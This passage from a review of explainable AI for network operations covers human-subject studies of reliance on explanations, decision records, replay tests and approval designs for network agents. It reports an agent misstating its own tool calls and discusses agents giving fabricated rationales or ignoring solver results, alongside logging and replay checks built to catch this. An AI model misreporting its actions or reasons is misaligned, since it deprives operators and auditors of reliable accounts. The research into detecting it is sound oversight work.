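| Prediction after a stated change | Says whether a rejection would stand with 8 spans instead of 13 | Share of correct predictions |
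| Error detection | Looks for outputs that are wrong | Share of wrong outputs found |
| Decision accuracy | Makes the final decision | Share of decisions that prove right |
| Time | Makes the final decision | Minutes taken |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepts or overrides each output | Share of right outputs accepted, and share of wrong outputs rejected |

The two prediction tasks measure comprehension, and the others measure usefulness. An engineer who understands a bad model should be able to predict its mistakes, so a high prediction score doesn't mean the model is good. To test error detection, researchers can introduce errors deliberately. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), researchers overrode a learned controller's choices at ten moments in each task and asked participants to report abnormal behaviour.

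Questionnaires about trust and satisfaction don't measure whether operators understand or decide better. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) surveyed 248 people and interviewed 24 about AI in security operations centres, where analysts investigate possible attacks. Participants were willing to accept explanations from less accurate systems if the explanations seemed relevant and cited evidence.

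### The same accuracy with fewer errors caught

Decision accuracy can also hide a problem. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions and 80 of them are right. An operator reviews all 100, either without explanations or with fluent ones:

| | Without explanations | With fluent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong decisions rejected (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct outcomes (of 100) | 82 | 82 |
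| Wrong decisions accepted | 10 | 16 |

Accuracy is the same, but operators detect 20% of errors, down from 50%. If accepting a wrong decision does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm rises from 58 units to 82.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones from a general willingness to accept. The ability is

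d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. The operator's d′ drops slightly, from 1.28 without explanations to 1.12 with them. The explanations mainly made the operator accept more decisions, both correct and incorrect, for a total of 94 instead of 82.

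### What people report and what they do

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert compared trust ratings with behaviour. They recruited 327 people online and kept 286 valid responses. Each participant judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged the same tweets again while seeing a classifier's verdicts.

The researchers varied the classifier's accuracy (97%, 76% or 3%) and the type of explanation, which gave nine groups. Faithful explanations highlighted the four words that had the most influence on the classifier's output, and false ones highlighted four random words. The remaining groups saw no highlights. To check the faithful highlights, the researchers ran each classifier on only the four highlighted words. The output matched the original for at least 97% of tweets, compared with 72% to 77% for random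 words.

The last column of this table shows how often participants switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one, as a share of their opportunities to do so:

| Classifier accuracy | Explanation | Self-reported trust | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
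| 76% | Random words | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random words | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

With the most accurate classifier, people who saw faithful explanations followed its errors most, while people who saw no explanation followed them least, despite reporting the most trust. Faithful explanations can therefore make over-reliance worse. However, this classifier made only about one error per participant, and the groups averaged 32 people, so the 36% represents at most about a dozen people. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous.

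Participants also misjudged their own understanding. The classifier with 3% accuracy always gave the opposite verdict to the one with 97% accuracy, so it was just as easy to predict. Without explanations, participants still rated its predictability at 2.1, compared with 3.2 for the accurate classifier.

Random highlights look like nonsense, so they are a poor substitute for a fluent but false explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would accept explanations that seem meaningful but misstate the model's reasons.

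### Predicting the model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured comprehension directly. They tested 32 undergraduates on two models, one that judged film reviews and one that predicted from census records whether a person earned over $50,000. The test on new cases had four stages:

1. The student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. The student predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 other cases.
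3. The student studied the original 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The student predicted the outputs for the same cases as in stage 2.

In the test on stated changes, students saw a case, the model's output and an altered version of the case. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

The model was wrong in half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed by working out the true answer. Without this precaution, a network engineer could score well at predicting a traffic classifier's output just by recognising attacks.

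Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods and found only two clear gains. On the census data, LIME raised the share of correct predictions by 11 percentage points from an average of 71% (95% confidence interval 2 to 20 points). A method that showed a similar past case raised the share correct on altered cases by 10 points from 63% (interval 1 to 18). The researchers made 20 comparisons, so about one would probably look significant by chance. Practice may also have contributed, because students saw every example and test case twice. Adding a group that repeated the stages without explanations would show how much of the gain came from practice.

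Students also rated the explanations from 1 to 7. On the census data, a rating one point higher was associated with a change of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points in correct predictions, so the ratings were little help in identifying explanations that worked. A combination of four methods received some of the highest ratings but improved predictions on this data by only 0.3 percentage points.

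Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied a similar test to network traffic in *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*. Ten evaluators, half with a background in machine learning and half in security, read explanations of a small decision tree's verdicts, then answered questions about whether changing one input would change the verdict. They averaged 17.3 out of 25 with explanations written by GPT-4 and 12.4 with a template that listed the tree's conditions.

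The study had no condition without an explanation, so it isn't clear whether the template helped at all. The template's score was about what someone would get by guessing "true" or "false". *eX-NIDS* (2025) criticises the study for not rigorously checking whether the explanations were correct. The quiz did check this indirectly, since its answer key came from the tree and a false account of the tree should lower the score. But it didn't cover the background knowledge about attacks that GPT-4 added.

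### Explanations and joint accuracy

A person who can predict a model may still not know when to overrule it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In every case with comparable figures, the AI alone was more accurate than the person with the AI. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75% and the AI alone 87%. People could therefore improve just by agreeing with the AI more often.

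Bansal and colleagues instead chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions from a law school entrance test. Those judging reviews earned a bonus if their accuracy was higher than they could reach by always following the AI.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. In the other tasks, explanations also gave no significant gain over showing only the answer and its confidence, even when the researchers had written or selected the explanations by hand.

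These averages reflect the same pattern as the invented example, in which explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, where explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task without help, which may have taught them to be wary.

Participants' satisfaction again did not match their performance. On beer reviews, 57% found the AI helpful when it showed only its confidence. This rose to 70% with hand-picked highlights that included a counterargument when confidence was low, but accuracy did not significantly improve.

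Explanations can still improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed data from Bansal and colleagues alongside an experiment on detecting deceptive text, and found that all three kinds of explanation in the deception experiment reliably helped. The benefit depends on how much useful information people would miss without the explanation.

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested a task closer to network operations, in which people check a classifier's alerts. The alerts concerned incomes and exam results, and most of the 159 participants were students. In one experiment, 102 students judged ten alerts before and after seeing SHAP values. They were right 59% of the time before and 61% after. The researchers concluded from a further test that the difference was smaller than five percentage points.

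A follow-up experiment with 57 participants also found no significant effect. Its 95% confidence interval ranged from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6, which is too wide to rule out a large benefit or harm. However, the SHAP values influenced what people considered. For one student's record, 11 of 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 2 of 20 who didn't see them.

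### Experiments with security analysts

Security analysts resemble network engineers more closely than students do, because they work through a stream of alerts under time pressure. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the largest experiment with analysts. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails into malicious and harmless. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open its written justifications. A control group of 52 worked without the agent, and a third group saw the emails in the agent's order but did not know about it.

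The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 received the verdict "not malicious", with the justification from a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. The table shows how often analysts reached the same conclusion as the agent:

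| Agent's verdict | Analysts with the agent | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

For "malicious" verdicts, the differences between the groups were not significant. For "not malicious" verdicts, analysts with the agent were more likely than the control group to agree with the verdict, whether or not it was correct, and they missed almost three times as many of the disguised threats. Their d′ on these verdicts was 1.18, compared with 1.34 for the control group. As in the invented example, the main change was that analysts were more willing to accept verdicts. Some of this extra willingness was reasonable, since Bono had told them that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

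The trial can't show how much of this effect came from the justifications, because no group saw verdicts alone. The verdict appeared on the main screen, while the justification was in a separate text file that some analysts may not have opened. The same problem affects the finding that analysts could identify up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono attributes about 83% of that gain to hiding the emails the agent judged harmless and 17% to the verdicts and explanations together. When analysts reviewed the whole queue, the agent saved them 11% of their time, which was not significant.

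Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent labels harmless, since they mostly agree with it. But analysts who saw the agent's false verdicts still caught 54% of the disguised threats, which nobody would catch under this procedure.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style:

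| Style | Accuracy | Time per alert | Reported workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The gap between reasons on request and confidence alone is large and significant, unlike the results of Bansal and colleagues, but it comes from only 96 judgements per style. Rajhans did not include a condition with the verdict alone or report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations. The study's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire, so it doesn't show whether people trusted the system at the right times. Rajhans observed that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically.

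Analysts can also ignore explanations in daily work. Smith, of Sandia National Laboratories, describes a cybersecurity operation where explanation tools increased trust, but analysts made little use of them and their decisions did not become more accurate. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how trust signals affect analysts' decisions.

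### Even less evidence from network engineers

Controlled experiments with working network engineers are even rarer. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a survey of models that forecast network performance, found that researchers often treat explanations as an add-on and do not tie them to operational decisions. Rezaei and colleagues had experts rate lightpath explanations but did not give them a decision to make.

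*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) studied 105 engineers, the largest group in any of these studies, as they built and ran a network of about 700 devices for a trade exhibition in Japan. The engineers used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that could search design documents, read trouble tickets and query devices. They rated 389 of its responses, 68.1% of them positively.

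The engineers rated only 9.7% of the chatbot's 4,007 responses. Because the rest were unrated, the true share of helpful responses could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. The study also had no control group, and the ratings covered all kinds of answers, not only explanations. Only 43.8% of the ratings from equipment vendors' specialists were positive, compared with about 70% of those from the other engineers. Nakamura and Eguchi suggest that the specialists misunderstood what the chatbot could do because they had received slides instead of a briefing.

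Other recent studies took place in real workplaces but had similar limits:

- *ARGUS* (2026) tested a fault-diagnosis agent on ten staged faults, then asked six on-call engineers in interviews how useful it seemed.
- *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) followed eight on-call engineers for eight weeks before and eight weeks after the introduction of an agent. Any change in the incidents between the two periods could affect the result.
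- *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant that gathered evidence in a security operations centre. Analysts chose whether to use it, so the cases with and without the assistant may differ in difficulty.

### A design for an operations centre

A network company could run a better experiment on recorded incidents, without risk to the live network:

1. **Choose the incidents.** Testers select past incidents with a confirmed cause and leave out engineers who worked on them. They keep the system's real mistakes and plant more if there are too few.
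2. **Prepare the conditions.** Each incident has three versions: the system's output alone, the output with a faithful explanation, and the output with an equally fluent false one. Engineers also handle some incidents without the system, which shows how well they do unaided.
3. **Check the explanations.** A fidelity test should clearly separate the faithful explanations from the false ones. Independent readers should find them similar in length, clarity and plausibility.
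4. **Assign the versions.** Every engineer works in all conditions but sees each incident only once. The versions rotate among engineers, so no condition gets the easier incidents.
5. **Set a time limit.** Engineers work during normal shift hours with a deadline based on how long such incidents usually take. They receive other alerts at the same time.
6. **Record the decisions.** Testers report the share of right outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs rejected separately, along with the time. Afterwards they tell the engineers which explanations were false.

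The false explanation should misstate the model's reasons but not the network's condition. For the lightpath that the model rejected because of its 13 spans, it could give the true occupancy of each link and blame the rejection on crowding. An engineer then can't expose it just by checking the figures. This control shows whether a benefit depends on the truth of the reasons:

| Result | Likely meaning |
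|---|---|
| Only faithful explanations improve decisions | Engineers use the reasons |
| Both kinds improve decisions equally | Something else helps, such as a prompt to look again |
| Both kinds increase acceptance of right and wrong outputs | The explanations persuade engineers without informing them |
| Only false explanations reduce error detection | Engineers follow the reasons, so an unfaithful explanation is dangerous |

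*Revelio* (2021) gave 20 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers up to 30 minutes to find each of six faults in networked software, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Because such an average excludes failed attempts, it can make a tool look better than it is if the tool helps people solve easy cases quickly but not hard ones. Testers should also report how many cases remained unsolved at the time limit.

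*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) points out that people may be more cautious in real decisions than in a questionnaire. Bono's payments partly addressed this by giving participants a stake in their answers, with four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless email.

Experiments should primarily measure the engineer's decision rather than the reasons the engineer gives for it. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* found that security analysts often identified real threats correctly but struggled to justify their decisions with accurate evidence.

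### Small samples and repeated measures

An operations centre may be able to spare only a dozen engineers. If each of them judges ten wrong outputs in one condition, the tester gets 120 judgements, but these are not independent, because a cautious engineer will tend to reject all ten. The equivalent number of independent judgements is

n = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of judgements, m is the number per engineer, and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same engineer. With ρ at 0.2, 120 judgements give about as much information as 43 independent ones. If engineers catch half of the errors, the 95% margin of error is 15 points, instead of the 9 points calculated by treating all 120 judgements as independent.

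If each condition has its own group of engineers, a tester needs about 11 engineers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 20% in the share of errors they catch. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% with the same probability takes about 110 per group. Using the same engineers in every condition reduces these numbers because it removes some of the variation between cautious and trusting people.

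The incidents are a sample as well. If everyone judges the same ten wrong outputs, one unusually obvious error affects the whole result. Weerts and colleagues addressed this in their follow-up experiment with a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks as well as between participants.

Realistic error rates make the experiment long. Showing each engineer ten wrong outputs in each of three conditions requires 30 wrong outputs. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, that means 150 incidents per engineer, or 25 hours at ten minutes each. Raising the share of wrong outputs to 50% reduces this to 10 hours, but engineers may notice and become more suspicious than they are at work. Running the experiment in short sessions over several weeks would make it practical to keep the realistic error rate.

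### Whether results from students carry over

Most of the evidence on prediction and reliance comes from students and people recruited online. Working engineers know more about networks, so they may catch errors that students would miss. They may also need explanations less, or reject faithful ones that conflict with their experience. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an aid for investigating intrusion alerts on non-experts and left tests with real analysts to future work.

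*An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning* (2020) found no correlation between security analysts' education or experience and their performance with two AI tools. But it tested only six analysts, too few to detect any but a very strong relationship.

The tendency to accept more of the system's output, right or wrong, appeared among both online participants and Bono's professional analysts, so network engineers may share it. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on how easily people can spot the system's errors without help. Students are therefore best suited to pilot tests that find confusing instructions or unusable incidents. To learn whether explanations help its night shift, a company has to test the people who work that shift.

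## Recording reasons at the time of the decision

An engineer who reads a fluent but false reason for a decision often has nothing to check it against. A decision record, the log made at the time of the decision, lets engineers and auditors catch many of the false reasons a language model generates, though it can't prevent them.

Reconstructing the reasons later is much less reliable. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that repeating a lookup may return a different value. The tool calls alone may not reveal the reason. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) describe two runs in which an agent checks whether a database is accepting connections. The calls are identical, but in one run the agent is working through a fixed list and in the other it is reacting to an error code. Vispute and Kadam therefore have the agent record its purpose, finding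 and conclusion at every step, though they acknowledge that it may still be rationalising.

### One rerouting decision, field by field

In an invented example, the link between cities A and B is nearly full. An agent proposes moving one customer's traffic to a route through C. The customer's contract limits delay to 40 milliseconds.

| Item | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time | 19:40:12 UTC |
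| 2 | Input snapshot | Link A–B carries 94 of 100 Gbit/s and drops 0.8% of packets. The customer's share is 20 Gbit/s. |
| 3 | Model and prompt version | Exact model version, sampling settings and full prompt |
| 4 | Tool calls and results | Delay through C: 31 ms. Delay through D: 48 ms. No maintenance on either route. |
| 5 | Alternatives | Route through D: too slow. Wait: packet loss would continue. |
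| 6 | Checks | Busiest link through C would rise from 55% to 75% of capacity. Command syntax and permissions are valid. |
| 7 | Approval | Engineer approved at 19:43, but only until 23:00. |
| 8 | Action | Routers accepted the command at 19:44. Link A–B carried 74 Gbit/s at 19:46. |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping rejected alternatives only when the system represented them. If the agent never considered D, an entry about D would be a fabricated rationale. The same source warns that a command can report failure after making part of a change, so item 8 includes a fresh measurement as well as the routers' reply.

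Item 3 matters because vendors may update hosted models without notice. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an auditor who reruns a decision, gets a different answer and can't tell whether the cause is random variation, a new model version or a changed input.

### A log the agent can't edit

Software can record most of these fields without the agent's cooperation. In the deployment that Vispute and Kadam describe, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. They propose placing a small program between the agent and its tools to copy every request and response. Other programs log shell commands and file changes. The agent can read these logs but can't alter them.

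A script then compares the logs with the agent's account and looks for hidden, invented or altered calls. Vispute and Kadam call the result a fidelity score, but it measures whether the agent reported its actions correctly, not whether the stated reasons drove the decision.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, similarly want tools to record the requests they receive and the recorder to be separate from the agent. *Janus* (2026) adds that the system must save the decision before acting on it. A reason saved at 19:40 can't have been adjusted to fit the traffic measured at 19:46.

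In Janus, fixed rules determine whether the agent's proposal may go ahead, so anyone with the record can recompute that result without the language model. For the rerouting decision, an auditor could confirm that the rules permitted the move but still wouldn't know why the agent chose C.

### Claims that point to a recorded item

A company can require the agent to cite an item in the record for every claim in its explanation. The agent could then write: "Link A–B was dropping packets (item 2). The route through D was too slow (item 4). The route through C had room (item 6)." If the agent added that traffic always peaks at 20:00, the software would delete that sentence or mark it as unsupported, because the record contains no traffic history.

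Software can easily check that an item exists and that the numbers match, but judging whether the item supports the claim is harder. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that links an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks behind them. A language model chooses the links, and Kim and colleagues warn that its choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. The tool keeps the original records visible so that reviewers can check the links.

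One of their two case studies shows why the links can help. A coding agent wrote a new function. After its tests passed, the agent checked how similar functions handled missing data, repaired its own and ran another test. The final report mentioned one passing run, while the linked record showed which test covered which behaviour. Similarly, a network engineer who reads "all checks passed" may not know that the checks covered only the syntax of a command.

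Citations don't prevent an agent from justifying its decision with true facts that played no part in it. Suppose the agent chose C because a worked example in its prompt used a route through C. All three sentences in its explanation would be true and correctly cited, but the rationale would still be fabricated.

### Testing a claim by replay

Replay means running a decision again from its recorded inputs. It can test the claim that the agent rejected D because of the delay:

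1. The tester restores the same model, prompt and input snapshot, and returns the recorded tool results whenever the agent makes a call.
2. The tester reruns the decision 20 times without changes. The agent chooses C 19 times.
3. The tester changes the delay through D from 48 to 25 milliseconds, gives D as much spare capacity as C, and reruns the decision 20 times. The agent still chooses C 19 times.
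4. The tester keeps these changes, removes the worked example from the prompt and reruns the decision again. The agent now chooses D 17 times.

The delay was a good reason to reject D, but the agent would have rejected D anyway. This test extends the evidence-removal test for diagnoses by changing the cited item's value instead of removing it.

*Chronicle* (2026) explains that running an agent again may not reproduce the original run, because language models can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, and tools may read a network that has since changed. Chronicle reruns chosen parts of a recorded run and takes everything else from the record. On six recorded failures, a full replay reproduced each run identically 20 times. Such a replay shows that the record is complete enough to reproduce the run, but it can't test the model's reasons because it never calls the model.

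Other claims concern one step in a long investigation, such as "the diagnosis went wrong when I trusted an old counter". *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the system to its state just before the named step, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. It repeats this several times and counts how often the agent succeeds. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that blaming an earlier step requires such a test. It also notes that two methods that run these tests do not report how accurately they reproduce the original run.

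Rerunning tools can reproduce their original results very accurately when the tools don't depend on a live system. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) reran agents' simulations from complete logs and compared 5,009 results with the stored reports. Of these, 4,971 were identical, and the rest differed only in line order. Live routers won't reproduce their earlier replies this reliably, so the record has to include those replies.

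### The O-RAN analyser: approval before action

Several recent designs build some of these ideas into the network's own software. One is for O-RAN, an architecture for mobile networks with open interfaces between radio equipment and control software. *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (Ngo, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates problems in such a network and asks an operator to approve its proposals.

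The agent works in three modes. In EVENT mode, it judges whether a batch of network events looks abnormal. In NEXT mode, it requests more evidence, such as logs or settings. In HUMAN mode, it presents its explanation and proposal, then waits for the operator. It has a limit of about five rounds. The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, can't change the network directly, because separate software applies any change after the operator approves it.

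Ngo and colleagues tested the agent on ping-pong handovers, in which a moving device switches back and forth between two radio cells. They deliberately misconfigured the handover settings and sent a robot dog with a camera along a path between the cells. The agent found that signal differences of less than 1 decibel were triggering handovers, and recommended less sensitive settings. After these were approved, the video frame rate was steadier than in a run without the agent.

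The test covered one scenario, and frame rate measures the effect of the new settings. The explanation was probably right about the network, because the researchers had planted the fault it named. They did not test whether the agent would have blamed the same settings if those settings had been normal, or whether an operator would have rejected a bad proposal.

The paper also shows why it is useful to record the exact change. In its simplified dialogue, the operator approves an offset of 4 decibels, a hysteresis of 4 decibels and a delay of 320 milliseconds before a handover, but the text gives the applied values as 6, 4 and 3. Some of these numbers may be codes rather than physical units, so the difference may be harmless. In a working network, an auditor would need the approval and action fields to check whether the operator had approved the change the system made.

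### TypoNet: the derivation as the explanation

*Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* goes further and moves much of the reasoning from the language model to a solver, a program that applies logical rules mechanically. In its system, TypoNet, a language model translates the company's database of devices, links and routing sessions into general rules about how networks behave. Another component searches for measurements that contradict each rule and sends faulty rules back for repair. The solver then uses the rules to answer engineers' questions without the language model.

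The finished set of 128 rules agreed with 97.4% of the network behaviour held back for testing. When the researchers switched off the search for contradictions, agreement fell to 41%. Building the set took three hours and cost $18.60.

The paper works through a planned shutdown of one port on a switch called spineB. Another switch, swX, normally sends traffic through that port. The solver derives the consequences one at a time:

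1. The port on spineB is down, so the uplink from swX to it is also down.
2. Video traffic can't use that uplink but has a backup, so swX redirects it there.
3. The backup link already has a high drop rate, so video service gets worse.
4. Control traffic has no backup, so swX can no longer reach its destination.
5. A further switch, torA, loses that destination too.

The derivation also serves as an explanation that is faithful to the solver, because it records the steps that produced the answer. Nobody has to write a separate account. An engineer who doubts the answer can check a single fact, such as whether control traffic really has no backup. Reading every step may take a while, since one query of this type used 23 rules across 11 hops. A language model could shorten the derivation, but its summary would need checking.

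The researchers also gave TypoNet to diagnosis agents as a tool. They used 96 incidents in an emulated network of 1,191 devices and scored how well the agents named the faulty ones. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the agent received | F1 for locating the fault |
|---|---|
| No TypoNet | 0.672 |
| The rules as plain text | 0.710 |
| Randomly shuffled rules | 0.55 |
| The rules and the solver | 0.757 |

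A little under half of the gain comes from reading the rules, and the rest comes from the solver. On the hardest incidents, where symptoms appeared far from the fault, TypoNet raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.82.

TypoNet also cut false alarms by a factor of two to three. Without it, frontier agents flagged a fault on almost every healthy network, so the false alarm rate with it is probably between a third and a half. That is still too high for an agent to act without someone checking its diagnosis.

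A derivation is also weaker evidence in diagnosis than in planning. The solver looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the symptoms, but a different set may have caused them. The agent then writes the final diagnosis and could misreport or ignore the solver's answer, so the derivation may not explain the agent's diagnosis. A tester could change the solver's answer and replay the diagnosis to see whether the agent follows the new answer.

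Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply formal methods to router configurations to show operators which settings the network needs to behave as intended. They note that explanations from language models aren't guaranteed to be correct.

### Record formats in Internet-Drafts

Auditors will need a common record format to compare the decisions of agents from different vendors. Several Internet-Drafts propose one, but none is a standard, and any of them may be changed or abandoned.

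*AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026) covers failures of agents themselves, including agents that manage networks. Each event must have a time, an actor, a type and a status, and should include the model and tool versions. A diagnosis must cite events in the original record. Pei allows the record to include an agent's explanation, but only if it is labelled as self-reported and not treated as an authoritative account of the model's computation. This version of the document expires on 22 January 2027.

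*A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) includes rerouting among its use cases. The operator sees the proposed change, the check results, the expected shift in traffic and the possible effects on other classes of traffic. The record must contain the input data, the choice of model, the operator's decision and the final command.

IETF's *A Framework for LLM-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also calls for a structured rationale for every configuration, but the data model in its appendix has no field for one. A system that stored only the listed fields would keep the configuration and a confidence score, but not the reason. This version expires on 2 January 2027. It is an individual proposal, although its history shows that a research group once mistakenly listed an earlier version as its own.

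The architecture by Kuehlewind and Birkholz is also a draft, and its May version expired on 19 November 2026. Its separate recorder would suit the rerouting example well because the company could combine it with the fields in the other two drafts.

### Models that are readable from the start

Records and replays would matter less if engineers could read the decision model itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that designers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions. It also argues that explaining a black box, a model whose workings people can't follow, is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and that most people never try to build a readable alternative.

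The usual reply is that network data is too complex for simple rules. Cui and colleagues write that defences based on rate limits and known attack patterns may adapt too slowly to produce precise filters from many kinds of measurement, and they make a similar point about fixed routing rules. *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* gives a practical reason why readable models are rare. Writing a formal model by hand takes expertise in both logic and networks, and the network changes before the model is finished.

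This only partly answers Rudin's argument. Fixed rules differ from a readable model trained on data, and neither source compares such a model with a black box on the same task. Some of the black boxes' apparent advantage may come from shortcuts like those found with Trustee. The trees that Metis extracted could replace the original video and data-centre controllers with little loss of performance, although a tree with 200 leaves is hard to read.

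The reply is stronger when the inputs are obscure, like the numbered bytes in the VPN detector's tree. Free text in tickets and logs is also hard to reduce to a few rules. A sensible order is to build the readable model first and compare it with the black box on data from another network. The company can then decide whether any remaining gain in accuracy is worth the loss of readability.

### What a record can't settle

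**Available or used.** *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* separates three stages. Let p be the share of runs in which an agent's own simulations produced the right value, s the share of those in which the agent saw it, and c the share of those in which it gave the matching answer. Then

accuracy = p × s × c + u

where u is the share of answers that were right although the agent had not seen the value. A complete log can establish p and s. Even c only shows that the answer matched what the agent saw, since the agent might have guessed. Similarly, the rerouting record proves that the agent received the delay through D, but only the replay showed that the delay had not decided the choice.

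TypoNet's solver can reach a false conclusion through valid steps if its model of the network is wrong. If someone removed the backup link yesterday and the database still lists it, the solver will derive that video traffic survives the shutdown, but the traffic will stop. According to the TypoNet paper, a model of a large network can be expected to become outdated within hours, and an outdated model is worse than none. TypoNet's general rules also omit vendor-specific features, which the paper says cause over 30% of production failures. In a test with 50 deliberately wrong rules, two went undetected. Wrong rules can do harm, since the agent was less accurate with the shuffled rules than with no rules.

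**Storage.** Vispute and Kadam estimate, from a stylised example, that the record of a ten-step investigation takes 25 to 130 kilobytes. The input snapshot can be far larger. At Alibaba Cloud, storing 26.4 megabytes of relevant alerts for each of 202 weekly incidents would take about 5.3 gigabytes a week, which is still manageable. But a classifier that labels 100,000 flows a second would fill 8.6 terabytes a day at one kilobyte per decision.

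The company then has to choose which records to keep. Pei warns that sampling can destroy evidence needed later, and recommends delaying the choice until it is clear whether something went wrong. The software by Vispute and Kadam deletes records after 14 days by default, but an auditor may arrive months later, so someone has to mark important records to be kept.

Records can contain passwords, customer data and details that would help an attacker. Pei suggests replacing sensitive text with a hash, a short code computed from the content. If the text has few possible values, an attacker can recover it by hashing each one and looking for a match. Removing the text entirely is safer, but a tester can't replay a decision exactly if part of its input is missing.

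### Do records change operators' work?

Companies already use related systems, but the published evidence doesn't show how much the records themselves help. *Loom* (2026) describes a diagnosis tool used in NVIDIA's data centres and calls an auditable evidence trail critical for adoption by experts. In one case, the tool traced a failed computing job to a faulty machine and identified 507 other affected machines. The paper's evidence from production consists of case studies like this one and doesn't compare engineers' work before and after the tool was introduced.

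Wang and colleagues tested Alibaba's agent on 17 months of real cases and reported 9.2% better accuracy than a baseline. The accuracy figure is for the agent's diagnoses, and the time savings they measured came from the whole tool. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers found more errors, and Vispute and Kadam present an evaluation plan without full results.

None of these studies compares operators who are given recorded or cited evidence with operators who are given the same output without it, so it is unknown whether engineers would open the records during an outage, or whether citations would simply make them more willing to accept the agent's answer. A company could find out by extending the operator experiment described earlier with a version that links to the record and with cases where the cited items are real but the conclusion is wrong.
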